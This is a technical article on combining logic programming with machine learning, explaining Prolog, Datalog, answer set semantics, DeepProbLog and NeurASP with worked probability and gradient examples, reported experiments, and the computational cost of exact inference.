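# Declarative and Logic Programming in Machine Learning: Technical Obstacles and the Case for Verifiable AI

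## Declarative programs and learned programs

In declarative programming, the programmer states what must be true of a result and leaves the steps of computing it to a general tool called a solver. In SQL, for example, a query describes the rows wanted, and the database system chooses how to find them. In an imperative language such as Python or C++, the programmer writes the steps. *Answer Set Programming*, a primer by Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner from a 2009 summer school, illustrates the difference with Sudoku. An imperative programmer has to devise a search through possible ways to fill the grid, whereas a declarative programmer states that every row, column and block contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, adds the digits already printed in the puzzle, and runs a solver on both.

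Logic programming is the best-known kind of declarative programming. A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a solver derives answers to queries. In machine learning, nobody writes the rules of a program such as a face recogniser, because an optimisation procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. The resulting program can handle photographs and speech, which are hard to describe in logic, but people have great difficulty finding out why it produced a particular output. A person can read a logic program and a tool can check it, but someone has to supply the facts and rules.

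In *Logic and Neural Networks*, Belle, Benedikt and colleagues trace the wish to combine declarative and learned programs to Alan Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Systems in which neural networks work together with symbolic rules or solvers are now called neurosymbolic.

### A program for a door

Suppose a company wants to control who may enter its building. In the notation most logic programming languages share, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", capital letters are variables, and lower-case names stand for particular objects.

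```
employee(ana).       employee(ben).
visitor(carl).       visitor(dora).
hosts(ana, carl).    hosts(ben, dora).
suspended(ben).

may_enter(X) :- employee(X), not suspended(X).
may_enter(X) :- visitor(X), hosts(Y, X), may_enter(Y).
```

The program has seven facts and two rules. An employee may enter unless suspended, and a visitor may enter if some host may. A query such as `?- may_enter(carl).` tests whether a statement follows from the facts and rules.

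The first step in running the program by hand is instantiation, which replaces the variables with particular people in every possible way. With four people, the employee rule has four instances and the visitor rule has sixteen, since X and Y vary separately. Each pass through the instances adds to a list the left-hand side of every instance whose conditions all hold. On the first pass, only Ana's instance of the employee rule succeeds, because `suspended(ben)` blocks Ben's. On the second pass, the visitor rule succeeds for Carl, whose host Ana is now on the list. The third pass adds nothing, so the run ends. Ana and Carl may enter, but not Ben or Dora, whose only host is Ben.

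For programs without negation, Eiter and colleagues write one such pass as an operator on sets of facts:

T(I) = { a : some instance a :- b₁, …, bₘ has all of b₁, …, bₘ in I }

Repeatedly applying T, starting from the empty set, leads to a set that T no longer changes. This set is the least model, the smallest set of facts that satisfies every rule, and it contains exactly the facts that follow from the program.

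The program contains no statement that Ana is in good standing. The solver handles "not" by trying to derive `suspended(ana)` and treating it as false when it fails, a procedure known as negation as failure. This relies on the closed-world assumption that whatever the program cannot derive is false. Under an open-world assumption, a missing record would leave it undecided whether Ana is suspended.

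New facts can invalidate earlier conclusions. Adding `suspended(ana)`, for example, takes away both Ana's and Carl's right to enter. The program's safety also depends on how complete its list of suspensions is, because someone whose suspension was never entered can still get in. A personnel department can perhaps vouch for such a list. If the facts came from a camera and a neural network, a suspension that the network failed to detect would have the same effect as no suspension.

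### Prolog, Datalog and answer set programming

Solvers differ in how they get from rules to answers, and the differences decide what a programmer can rely on.

Prolog, whose first version dates from 1972, starts from the query and works backwards. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) lists among its defining features unification, which finds values for variables that make two expressions identical, and an automatic depth-first search for a proof. Asked whether Carl may enter, Prolog tries the employee rule, fails to prove `employee(carl)`, backs up and tries the visitor rule. Carl is a visitor, and `hosts(Y, carl)` matches a fact if Y is Ana, so Prolog must now prove `may_enter(ana)`. It does so with the employee rule, without ever considering Dora.

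This is efficient, but the order of the search matters. Suppose two visitors, Eve and Finn, name each other as hosts. To prove that Eve may enter, Prolog tries to prove that Finn may, which requires proving that Eve may, and so on forever. Eiter and colleagues give a similar example in which swapping two conditions of a list-reversing rule makes a query run forever, even though the rule's logical meaning is unchanged. They reasonably ask whether programming in Prolog is truly declarative. Some Prolog systems prevent many of these loops by storing the answers to earlier subqueries, but the programmer usually has to specify where to use this.

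Datalog is a smaller language that developed around databases. It runs forwards, as in the hand computation above, and derives all consequences of the facts. It halts on Eve and Finn without admitting either, because nothing outside their circle supports either claim. Krötzsch (2025) states in *Modern Datalog* that, in general, applying the rules in any order leads to the same set of facts after finitely many steps.

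The guarantee comes from restrictions on the language. Basic Datalog has only constants, whereas Prolog can build ever larger terms, such as the father of the father of Joe. Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca (1989), in *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog*, add two safety conditions: facts contain no variables, and every variable on the left of a rule also occurs on its right. Only finitely many facts are then derivable, so a process that adds at least one new fact per pass must stop. Basic Datalog also lacks negation, so the door program needs an extension that works in layers, computing all the `suspended` facts before any `may_enter` facts. This works as long as no predicate depends on its own negation. Even in Datalog, the way a programmer writes the rules affects speed, and Krötzsch points out that no algorithm can decide in general whether some of a program's rules are redundant. He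 treats declarativity as an ideal for the design and use of languages, which seems right.

Answer set programming takes on the programs for which layers fail. Suppose that one of two guards must be on duty:

```
on_duty(ana) :- not on_duty(ben).
on_duty(ben) :- not on_duty(ana).
```

Each rule applies only if the other's conclusion is not true. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, gave such programs a meaning by defining stable models. To test a candidate set M of true facts, we delete every rule that has a condition "not B" with B in M, then remove the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The reduced program has no negation, so it has one least model, and M is stable if it equals that model. For M = {on_duty(ana)}, the lower rule is deleted, the upper one becomes the fact `on_duty(ana)`, and the least model is M. By symmetry, {on_duty(ben)}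 is also stable. The empty set is not stable, because both rules become facts. The set with both guards is not stable either, because both rules are deleted and the least model is empty. Some programs have no stable model; the standard example is the single rule `p :- not p`.

Gelfond and Lifschitz counted programs with several stable models among those to which their semantics did not apply. Answer set programming later put such programs to use. The programmer writes rules so that each stable model, or answer set, is one solution of the problem, such as a duty roster or a completed Sudoku. A rule with an empty left-hand side acts as a constraint and discards solutions. With `suspended(ben)` among the facts, the line `:- on_duty(X), suspended(X).` leaves only the roster with Ana. When several models remain, a query can count as true if it holds in every model (cautious reasoning) or in at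 least one (brave reasoning), and anyone who uses the answer to control a lock needs to know which definition the solver uses.

### Functions that nobody wrote

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed transfer function; layers of such units turn, say, the pixels of a photograph into a probability that the face is Ana's. Training needs a loss L(w), a number that measures how far the outputs under weights w lie from the desired ones. Gradient descent then repeats one small step,

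w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where the gradient ∇L(w) lists how fast the loss changes with each weight and η sets the size of the step. The method works only if a slight change in the weights makes a measurable difference to the loss.

True-or-false logic breaks this condition. Suppose the door rule treats "this is Ana" as true when the network's probability p exceeds 0.5, and the loss is 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one. If Ana stands in front of the camera and p is 0.30, the door stays shut and the loss is 1. If a small improvement in the weights raises p to 0.31, the door still stays shut and the loss is still 1. The gradient is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at the threshold, so gradient descent cannot use it to improve the weights.

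The usual fix is to keep the probabilities and compute with them. If the door requires a matching face (p = 0.3) and a valid badge (q = 0.9), and the two readings are independent, the probability that both hold is pq = 0.27. Its derivative with respect to p is q, or 0.9, so a gradient now reaches the face network through the rule's "and". At a workshop whose contributions are collected in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024), Luc De Raedt, a computer scientist at KU Leuven, argued more generally that probability, broadly understood, is what gives logic a quantitative and differentiable component. Other fixes replace "and" and "or" with smooth functions that need not be probabilities.

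### One rule, three uses

People in this field use a rule such as "a suspended person never enters" in three different ways, and what the rule guarantees depends on the use.

When the rule is part of a program, it produces the decision. The solver cannot admit someone the facts list as suspended, and any mistake must come from the facts or the rules.

When the rule is used as a training signal, it adds a penalty to the loss whenever the network gives high probability to both "suspended" and "enter". After training, only the rule's influence on the weights remains. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) call this soft encoding and note that the resulting networks often do not encode the knowledge exactly, especially where it conflicts with the data. The older alternative was to set the weights by hand so that the network provably implements the rules,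 but further training can erase the rules.

When the rule is used as a specification, it states precisely what the finished system must not do, but plays no part in the system's decisions or training. A verifier tries to prove that the system complies or to find a counterexample. In the same workshop volume, Yanhong A. Liu remarks that without a rigorous specification there is "nothing to verify against", which is true of any system, however it was made. She also claims that methods in which a language model takes the lead cannot be trustworthy. This is the thesis of a short position paper without experiments, and it needs more support than the remark about specifications does.

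### The question at PADL 2024

A panel at the symposium on Practical Aspects of Declarative Languages (PADL), held in London on 15 January 2024, asked outright what stands between these languages and machine learning. The programme entry for PADL's *Declarative Languages for Safe AI* (2024) names Ekaterina Komendantskaya, of Heriot-Watt University and the University of Southampton, as chair. The panellists were Gopal Gupta (University of Texas at Dallas), Wen Kokke (University of Edinburgh), Claudia Faggian (Université de Paris and CNRS), Alessandro Bruni (IT University of Copenhagen) and Younesse Kaddar (University of Oxford). They had four questions before them:

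- What are the main technical and conceptual problems in applying declarative languages to machine learning and AI?
- Which big challenges in machine learning would benefit from the declarative languages community?
- What obstacles currently hold back adoption?
- Does the community need a working group or workshop series of its own for this research?

The entry lists no answers, but its questions are useful because they separate technical problems from obstacles to adoption. A method that works well may still find few users, and solving a mathematical problem does not make a tool easier to install. PADL (2024) also uses "declarative" broadly to include functional programming, databases, constraint programming and theorem proving, so the panel's subject was wider than Prolog and related languages. The next morning, the chair gave a keynote on verification, Komendantskaya's *Whats and Whys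 of Neural Network Verification* (2024), which included a demonstration of Vehicle, a tool for writing specifications of neural networks.

### Five ways of joining logic and learning

The problems depend on where the logic and the network connect. There are five main arrangements, and the door example can illustrate all of them.

1. Networks inside programs. The camera network supplies facts with probabilities attached, such as 0.9 for "this is Ana", and the solver reasons from them. De Raedt's recipe is to start from a logic, add a probabilistic interpretation and turn networks into "neural predicates", that is, predicates whose probabilities come from a network.

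2. Rules in training. The company trains one network to decide about entry directly and uses its access rules to shape the loss, or builds them into the last layer so that forbidden outputs cannot occur.

3. Rules learned from data. From a log of who got in and who did not, together with facts about staff and visitors, an algorithm searches for rules that explain the log. This is inductive logic programming. A neighbouring line of work extracts rules from a network after training.

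4. Programs written by language models. A manager types the access policy in English, and a language model translates it into rules or passes the question to a solver. Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, in the volume that Nerode and Liu edited, showed GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, failing a puzzle about three houses, their owners and their pets, and made the case for giving such models formal reasoning tools. The translation is then the place to watch, since a solver executes a wrong rule as faithfully as a right one.

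5. Rules as specifications. The network stays as it is, and a verifier checks it against the rule before anyone installs it, or a separate component blocks forbidden actions while the system runs. The rule can come from someone who had no part in building the network, such as a customer or a regulator.

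## Putting a neural network inside a logic program

Each fact in the door program is either listed or absent, so the program cannot represent a neural network's output that the person on camera is Ana with probability 0.9. Probabilistic logic programming allows facts to have probabilities. Luc De Raedt and colleagues introduced ProbLog, one of its main languages, in 2007. DeepProbLog extends ProbLog with a single construct that lets a neural network supply the probabilities.

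### Possible worlds

A ProbLog program combines ordinary rules with facts that carry probabilities. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, explain it with a standard example about a burglar alarm:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.

0.5::hears(mary).
0.4::hears(john).
calls(P) :- hears(P), alarm.
```

Each probabilistic fact works like an independent toss of a biased coin. There is a burglary with probability 0.1 and none with probability 0.9, whatever happens with the other facts. Tossing all the coins once gives a set F of true facts. The rules then add everything that follows from F, and the result is a possible world, written w_F. The four facts here give 16 worlds. With 𝓕 for the set of all probabilistic facts and p_f for the probability of fact f, the probability of a world and the probability of a query q are

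P(w_F) = ∏_{f ∈ F} p_f · ∏_{f ∈ 𝓕∖F} (1 − p_f)

P(q) = Σ_{F : q ∈ w_F} P(w_F)

The query `calls(mary)` does not depend on whether John hears the alarm, which leaves eight combinations of the other three facts. Mary calls in the three where she hears the alarm and there is only an earthquake (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09), only a burglary (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04), or both (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01). The probability that she calls is the sum of these, 0.14.

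Adding the probabilities of the two proofs gives too high a result, because it counts the worlds with both an earthquake and a burglary twice. The proof through the earthquake has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the proof through the burglary has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the sum is 0.15. Exact inference takes a lot of computation because it has to avoid this double counting.

Only the basic facts have to be independent. John calls with probability 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.112, and both call with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.056, more than three times what it would be if their calls were independent. The calls are correlated because the same alarm causes both. A programmer who knows of a common cause can therefore write it into the program.

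Some uncertain things have more than two outcomes. For these, ProbLog has the annotated disjunction, a list of alternatives of which one comes true:

`0.4::earthquake(none); 0.4::earthquake(mild); 0.2::earthquake(severe).`

### The neural predicate

In DeepProbLog, a network fills in the probabilities of such a list. The usual demonstration is digit addition, for which the input is two images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and the output is their sum. The program has two lines:

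```
nn(net, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
total(Image1, Image2, S) :- digit(Image1, D1), digit(Image2, D2), S is D1 + D2.
```

The first line declares a neural predicate. For each image, the network `net` outputs ten probabilities that add up to one, and these become the probabilities of `digit(Image,0)` to `digit(Image,9)`. The second line defines addition, so the network does not need to learn any arithmetic.

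To answer a query, DeepProbLog first instantiates the rules relevant to it. If the query is whether the digits in two images add up to 1, this step keeps only the digits 0 and 1, since no larger digit can be part of the sum. The system then runs the network on each image and writes the outputs into the program. The result is an ordinary ProbLog program, which ProbLog's solver compiles as usual into an arithmetic circuit of sums and products.

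### Learning digits from sums

The training data for digit addition consist of pairs of images with their sum. Nobody tells the system which digits the images show. Suppose a pair has the label 5 and the half-trained network produces these probabilities:

- image 1 is a 3 with probability 0.8 and a 2 with probability 0.2;
- image 2 is a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4.

There are two ways to reach 5, and they exclude each other, so here the proofs can simply be added:

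P(sum = 5) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56

The network's outputs also give probability 0.32 to a sum of 6 and 0.12 to a sum of 4. Training minimises the loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Here L = −ln 0.56 ≈ 0.58, and it would be 0 if the correct sum, 5, had probability 1.

For the gradient, Manhaeve and colleagues attach to every number a in the calculation the list ∇a of its derivatives with respect to the digit probabilities. Adding two numbers adds their lists, and multiplying them follows the product rule:

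(a, ∇a) ⊗ (b, ∇b) = (ab, b∇a + a∇b)

The proof "3 and 2" thus has the value 0.48, and its derivatives are 0.6 for "image 1 is a 3" and 0.8 for "image 2 is a 2". Dividing the derivatives of P by −0.56 gives the derivatives of the loss. The last column of the table requires one more step, explained below.

| Reading | Probability | Derivative of P | Derivative of L | Derivative of L for the network's score |
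|---|---|---|---|---|
| image 1 is a 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.07 | −0.06 |
| image 1 is a 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.71 | +0.06 |
| image 2 is a 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −1.43 | −0.26 |
| image 2 is a 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.36 | +0.26 |

All four derivatives of L with respect to the probabilities are negative, so raising any of the four probabilities lowers the loss. If the images really show a 3 and a 2, the gradient reinforces the wrong proof, "2 and 3", along with the right one.

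The two proofs cannot both grow, however, because the probabilities for each image must add up to one. The network computes a score for each digit, and its last layer, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of L with respect to a digit's score is the digit's current probability minus the share of the successful proofs' total probability that comes from proofs using that digit. For "image 1 is a 3" this is 0.8 − 0.48/0.56 ≈ −0.06. A training step therefore raises the scores for "3 and 2" and lowers those for "2 and 3", which strengthens the already stronger proof and weakens the other.

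From the scores, the gradient travels on into the network by the chain rule. For any weight θ,

dL/dθ = (∂L/∂P) · Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ) · (∂pᵢ/∂θ)

The logic program provides the middle factor and ordinary neural network software provides the last one, and neither computation depends on how the other works internally.

The label does not determine which proof is right. If image 1 were a badly written 2 and image 2 a badly written 3, every number in the table would be the same, and the step would reinforce the network's mistake. Other examples have to correct it. A sum of 0 can only be 0 + 0, and a sum of 18 can only be 9 + 9, so these pairs teach the network what a 0 and a 9 look like. Once it recognizes a 0, pairs that sum to 1 teach it what a 1 looks like, and so on. On some tasks the data contain no such unambiguous examples, and a network can learn wrong digits that satisfy every label.

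### NeurASP and stable models

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) connects a network to answer set programming in much the same way. Each network output becomes a choice rule, which makes the solver pick exactly one digit per image. Digit addition has 100 stable models, one for every pair of digits. The label is added as a constraint that discards all models with a different sum. For the label 5, six models remain, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0, and the system adds up their probabilities. In the example above, four of the six have probability zero, so the result is again 0.56.

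NeurASP's gradient formula differs slightly from DeepProbLog's because it includes the competition between readings of an image, which DeepProbLog handles through softmax. For each reading, the formula adds the contributions of the surviving models that contain it and subtracts those of the surviving models that contain a different reading of the same image. For image 1, this gives +0.36 for the 3 and −0.36 for the 2, where a positive number means that the probability should be raised. A digit that occurs in none of the six models, such as 7, gets −1.79.

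A new problem arises when the network's reading does not settle everything. Recall the two guards from the answer set example, each of whom is on duty if the other is not. Suppose that these rules apply only at night and that a network judges from a camera image that it is night with probability 0.7. The reading "night" then has two stable models, one with Ana on duty and one with Ben, and the probability 0.7 has to be divided between them. NeurASP divides it evenly:

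P(I) = (product of the probabilities of the readings in I) / (number of stable models with the same readings)

NeurASP gives a probability of 0.35 that Ana is on duty. This assumes an even split, which nothing in the rules supports. Ana taking every night shift would be just as consistent with them. Cautious reasoning, which requires a statement to be true in every model, would give 0, so 0.35 is not a guaranteed minimum. Brave reasoning, which requires it to be true in at least one model, would give 0.7.

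Yang and colleagues also require every possible reading to have at least one stable model. Without this condition, a reading whose rules contradict each other would contribute nothing to the total probability, which would then fall below one.

The programmer gains a richer language than DeepProbLog's, with defaults, counting and optimisation. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) describes newer software that can reproduce both systems, and treats the difference between them as a matter of implementation: enumerating symbolic structures, attaching the network's scores, and combining them. This is right for digit addition, but it leaves out the even split, which is a decision about meaning.

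### The first experiments

In 2018, Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, that sorted pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and ended up more accurate. It also added three-digit numbers after training on single digits only, which the other network could not do at all. An extended paper, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, has the accuracies on unseen test pairs:

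| Task | Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single digits | 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| Two single digits | 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| Two single digits | 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |
| Two two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 95.2% | 60.9% |
| Two two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 87.2% | 1.3% |
| Two two-digit numbers | 150 | 72.7% | 0.8% |

The gap widens as training data become scarcer, as one would expect, because DeepProbLog was given the definition of addition and the other system had to infer it from examples. On this task, knowing the rule can replace many training examples, but the comparison is less informative about tasks for which nobody can write the rule down. With 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so some training runs went badly wrong.

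A variation with random labels shows more clearly what the programming language contributes. Manhaeve and colleagues replaced a fraction of the sums with random numbers and extended the program to learn the probability that a label is random. When 80% of the labels were random, the convolutional network reached 8.8% accuracy, the original DeepProbLog program 46.4% and the extended program 73.2%. The extended program also estimated the fraction of random labels at 0.803.

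In other experiments, a network supplied a missing part of a program. One program implemented the bubble sort algorithm, except for the decision whether to swap two neighbouring numbers, which the network had to learn. Trained on lists of two to six numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 without error. An earlier system, differentiable Forth, also did so after training on lists of two or three numbers, but its accuracy dropped to 20.7% after training on lists of four. In another experiment, DeepProbLog learned a game with a coin and two urns of coloured balls from 256 games labelled only with their outcome. It learned to recognise the coin and the colours, and it also learned the coin's bias and the mixture of colours in each urn. It then predicted the outcomes of all 64 test games correctly.

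On digit addition, NeurASP matched DeepProbLog's accuracy at each stage of training and took less time. The Sudoku experiments of Yang and colleagues are more interesting because they use the rules in two ways. In one experiment, a network read the digits from an image of a Sudoku board and the rules corrected its mistakes. After training on only 15 boards, the network alone read 15% of test boards without a mistake. Requiring the digits to obey the row, column and box constraints raised this to 49%, and requiring the puzzle to have a solution raised it to 71%. With 25 training boards, the rules were no longer needed to correct the network. The same network also worked for variants of Sudoku, such as one with extra constraints on the diagonals, when only the rules were changed.

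In the other Sudoku experiment, a network learned to solve puzzles given as text, with the rules used only during training. Training with the rules raised the share of fully solved boards from 29.1% to 66.5%. About a third of the answers were still wrong, which cannot happen when the solver itself fills in a correctly read board.

Adding rules does not always improve training. In a third task, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a small grid from which some edges had been removed. Training with rules that describe a connected path and favour short ones raised the share of correct answers from 22.4% to 40.1%. Adding a rule that the path must not use a removed edge lowered the share to 22.7%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the network could not generalise from this rule because the removed edges differ between examples.

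### What recent systems reach

Digit addition is still a common test, and recent accuracies are only slightly higher than the old ones. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), which also learns from sums alone, reaches 94.2% with 3,000 pairs of single digits, compared with 92.2% for DeepProbLog. A second variant reaches 94.6%. *NeSyCat Torch* explains that there is little left to gain because even a classifier that gets 99% of digits right reads every digit of two N-digit numbers correctly with probability 0.99^(2N), which is 98% for single digits and 92% for four-digit numbers. Systems that maximise the same probability of the correct sum should end up near this limit, however they compute that probability.

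Progress has mostly been in handling longer numbers. On four-digit numbers, DeepProbLog runs out of time, while *NeSyCat Torch* reaches 92.0% accuracy. A-NeSI, which trains a network to approximate the logical inference, reaches 92.6%. When *DPNL* (2026) gave exact and approximate systems the same short training, the exact ones were clearly more accurate on numbers with three or more digits. The paper rightly warns that this doesn't show a limit of approximation, since A-NeSI does better with much longer training.

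*Casper* (2026) tests sums of up to 1,024 digits, using a hypothetical reader with 99.5% accuracy per digit as its reference. This reader would get all 1,024 digits right about 0.6% of the time, so even with perfect arithmetic, almost every sum of that length would be wrong, except for a few in which the errors cancel out.

Rader and Russo (2026) argue in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* that NeurASP's reported failures on harder tasks were due to slow code, not the method. Their faster version learns arithmetic with images of playing cards to high accuracy. This task has dozens of concepts and tens of thousands of stable models per label.

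Another line of work assigns probabilities to proof steps instead of possible worlds. In *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025), a network scores the possible next steps of a proof. Each proof's probability is the product of its step probabilities, and a query's probability is the sum over all its successful proofs. These probabilities describe how a prover behaves rather than how likely events are. In the alarm program, the earthquake rule and the burglary rule would have to share a total probability of one, although both events can happen on the same day. This hardly matters for digit addition, because each image shows only one digit and no two proofs can hold at once.

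### Exact rules, uncertain facts

In DeepProbLog and NeurASP, training never alters the rules. If the network reads a 3 and a 2, the sum is always 5. A penalty in the loss can't guarantee this. The fixed rules are also why the trained digit network could be applied to longer numbers without further training, scoring 93.4% on two-digit addition.

The program outputs a probability, which someone has to turn into a decision. Suppose the camera network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the person being Ana and 0.1 to the person being Ben, who is suspended. The door program derives with probability 0.9 that the person may enter. If the company opens the door whenever this probability is above 0.8, and the network's probabilities are accurate, it will let Ben in about once in ten such cases, even though the program applies the rule about suspended employees correctly every time.

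The construction also assumes that a person supplies the rules. DeepProbLog can learn a probability inside a program or fill in a missing part, but the sorting experiment began with bubble sort already written. The training signal also usually comes only through these rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) found that most frameworks supervise the final output, and it praises DomiKnowS, a Python framework, for accepting a separate loss for each concept. But DeepProbLog can also use extra labels, as in an experiment with a simplified poker game where a tenth of the examples named the otherwise hidden card.

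The programmer must write a finite list of the concepts in advance, and the network distributes all its probability over that list. A digit network shown the letter A still outputs probabilities for digits. A face network with only four names would have to assign one of them to a stranger, unless the list has an entry for everyone else. Yang and colleagues include such an entry, `other`, in an example about recognising cars and people.

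The assumption easiest to overlook is that the basic facts are independent. This is reasonable for two separately written digits, but much less so in *Grounding Investor Views* (Florencio, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments that proposes a way to choose investments. One of its rules rates a company's shares as promising if they are undervalued, its earnings are strong and its finances are healthy. The program multiplies the three probabilities, so if each is 0.6, the result is 0.22. But all three judgements draw on the same company's figures. If they depended entirely on whether one set of accounts was honest, they would be true or false together, and the correct result would be 0.6. As in the burglar alarm example, the programmer can fix this by adding a separate fact for the common cause, but only after noticing that there is one.

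## What exact logical inference costs

Digit addition with two images involves only 100 combinations of digits, and the burglar alarm program has only 16 possible worlds. In exact inference on larger problems, instantiation can produce too many copies of the rules, and adding up the probabilities of the possible worlds can take too long even for a program with few rules.

### Copies of rules

Take a rule that defines which points of a network can be reached from which others:

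```
path(X, Z) :- path(X, Y), edge(Y, Z).
```

Each of its three variables can stand for any object, so n objects give n³ copies. That makes 1,000 copies for 10 objects, a million for 100 and a billion for 1,000. With a fourth variable, 1,000 objects would give a trillion.

A solver does not have to write out all of these copies. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) counts 10 × 10 × 19 = 1,900 copies of the digit addition rule, whose variables are two digits and their sum. A solver that works backwards from the query needs only one copy if the sum is 0 and five if it is 4. A Datalog system instead uses only the copies whose conditions match facts it already has. If each of 1,000 points has edges to three others, at most three million of the billion copies of the path rule can apply.

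That saving depends on most edges being absent. A neural network that judges every pair of points gives each of the million possible edges a probability, which may be tiny but is rarely zero, so the solver can't exclude any copy. The programmer can treat edges with probabilities below some threshold as absent, but then the result is no longer exact. Leaving the variables in place doesn't help much either. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) notes that systems whose rules contain variables usually end up instantiating them, and that the counting problem described next is much harder still for rules with variables.

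### Counting worlds

Once the variables are gone, a query becomes a formula over the uncertain facts. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the possible worlds in which it is true, as in the burglar alarm example. Computing this sum is called weighted model counting.

With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible worlds. Twenty facts give about a million, and 300 facts give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some formulas allow a shortcut, but van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) point out in *A-NeSI* that the general problem is #P-hard.

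The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check, such as counting the ways to complete a Sudoku. The better-known class NP contains the matching yes-or-no problems, such as deciding whether the Sudoku has a solution. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every problem in #P. Nobody has found a fast method for any #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

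Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. If every condition has the form "a or b", without negation, making every fact true satisfies them all, yet counting the solutions is #P-hard. Weighted model counting is at least as hard as plain counting, because if each of the n facts has probability 1/2, multiplying the formula's probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions.

All this concerns the worst case. It leaves room for methods that are fast on many useful formulas.

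### From a formula to a circuit

Knowledge compilation is the main such method, and the one DeepProbLog uses. It turns a formula into an arithmetic circuit, a graph of sums and products.

The obvious translation replaces "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication. For "burglary or earthquake", with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, this gives 0.3, which again counts the case of both events twice. The compiler therefore first rewrites the formula:

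burglary ∨ earthquake = burglary ∨ (¬burglary ∧ earthquake)

The two alternatives on the right can never both be true, so adding their probabilities is safe. The two parts of the "and" have no fact in common, so multiplying is safe too, given that the facts are independent. With b and e for the two probabilities, the circuit computes

P = b + (1 − b) · e = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

Derkinderen and colleagues derive the same circuit from the sum over possible worlds:

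b·e + b·(1 − e) + (1 − b)·e = b·(e + (1 − e)) + (1 − b)·e = b + (1 − b)·e

The bracket e + (1 − e) equals 1 and can be removed, because a burglary sets off the alarm whether or not there is also an earthquake. With 20 possible causes of the alarm instead of two, there are over a million worlds, but applying the same simplification repeatedly gives a circuit with only 19 additions, 19 multiplications and 19 subtractions. The circuit also gives the derivatives of P, which in the two-cause example are 1 − e = 0.8 with respect to b and 1 − b = 0.9 with respect to e.

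The circuit's shape depends on the formula, not the probabilities, so the same circuit works when the networks supply new values of b and e for each video and seismic reading. Digit addition needs one circuit with 19 outputs, one for each possible sum, and this circuit works for every pair of training images. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) describes this approach as "compile once and evaluate often". Compilation is #P-hard but happens once, while training evaluates the circuit many thousands of times, and each evaluation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The approach helps less when every example has its own formula, as with a new road map, because the system may have to compile each time.

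Compilation saves work only where different cases lead to the same remaining calculation. If a formula links nearly all its facts, few calculations can be shared, and the circuit can grow exponentially. For digit addition, Maene and colleagues report circuits of 776 nodes for single digits, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers. Each extra digit multiplies the number of ways to reach a sum by about ten. Van Krieken and colleagues count 6 ways to make 13 from two digits and 64 ways to make 135 from two two-digit numbers.

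This growth occurs because the program treats each number as a whole. Derkinderen and colleagues also tested a program that adds column by column, as taught in school, passing only a carry of 0 or 1 from one column to the next. Inference took 5.15 milliseconds per batch of examples for single digits and 6.06 for ten-digit numbers, with 85% of the ten-digit sums correct. They warn that such a rewrite is not always possible. Both programs define addition correctly, but only the second makes ten-digit numbers feasible, which counts against the idea that a declarative programmer can leave the "how" to the solver.

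### Keeping only the likeliest proofs

Scallop, a language based on Datalog, avoids the full count. Every fact carries a tag, and the programmer chooses the tags and how "and" and "or" combine them (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023, *Scallop*). A set of tags with these two operations, plus a tag each for true and false, forms a provenance semiring. The choice affects the answer to queries such as the earlier one about whether Mary calls, which has an exact probability of 0.14.

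| Tag on each fact | "Or" | "And" | Result for `calls(mary)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| a number from 0 to 1 | take the larger | take the smaller | 0.2 |
| the likeliest proof | keep the likelier proof | join the proofs | 0.10 |
| the two likeliest proofs | merge, keep the best two | join, keep the best two | 0.14 |

In the middle row, the solver keeps the proof through the earthquake and drops the one through the burglary. This makes the result too low and also changes the gradient. The exact derivative with respect to the burglary's probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With only the earthquake proof it is 0, so a network that detects burglaries would learn nothing from this example.

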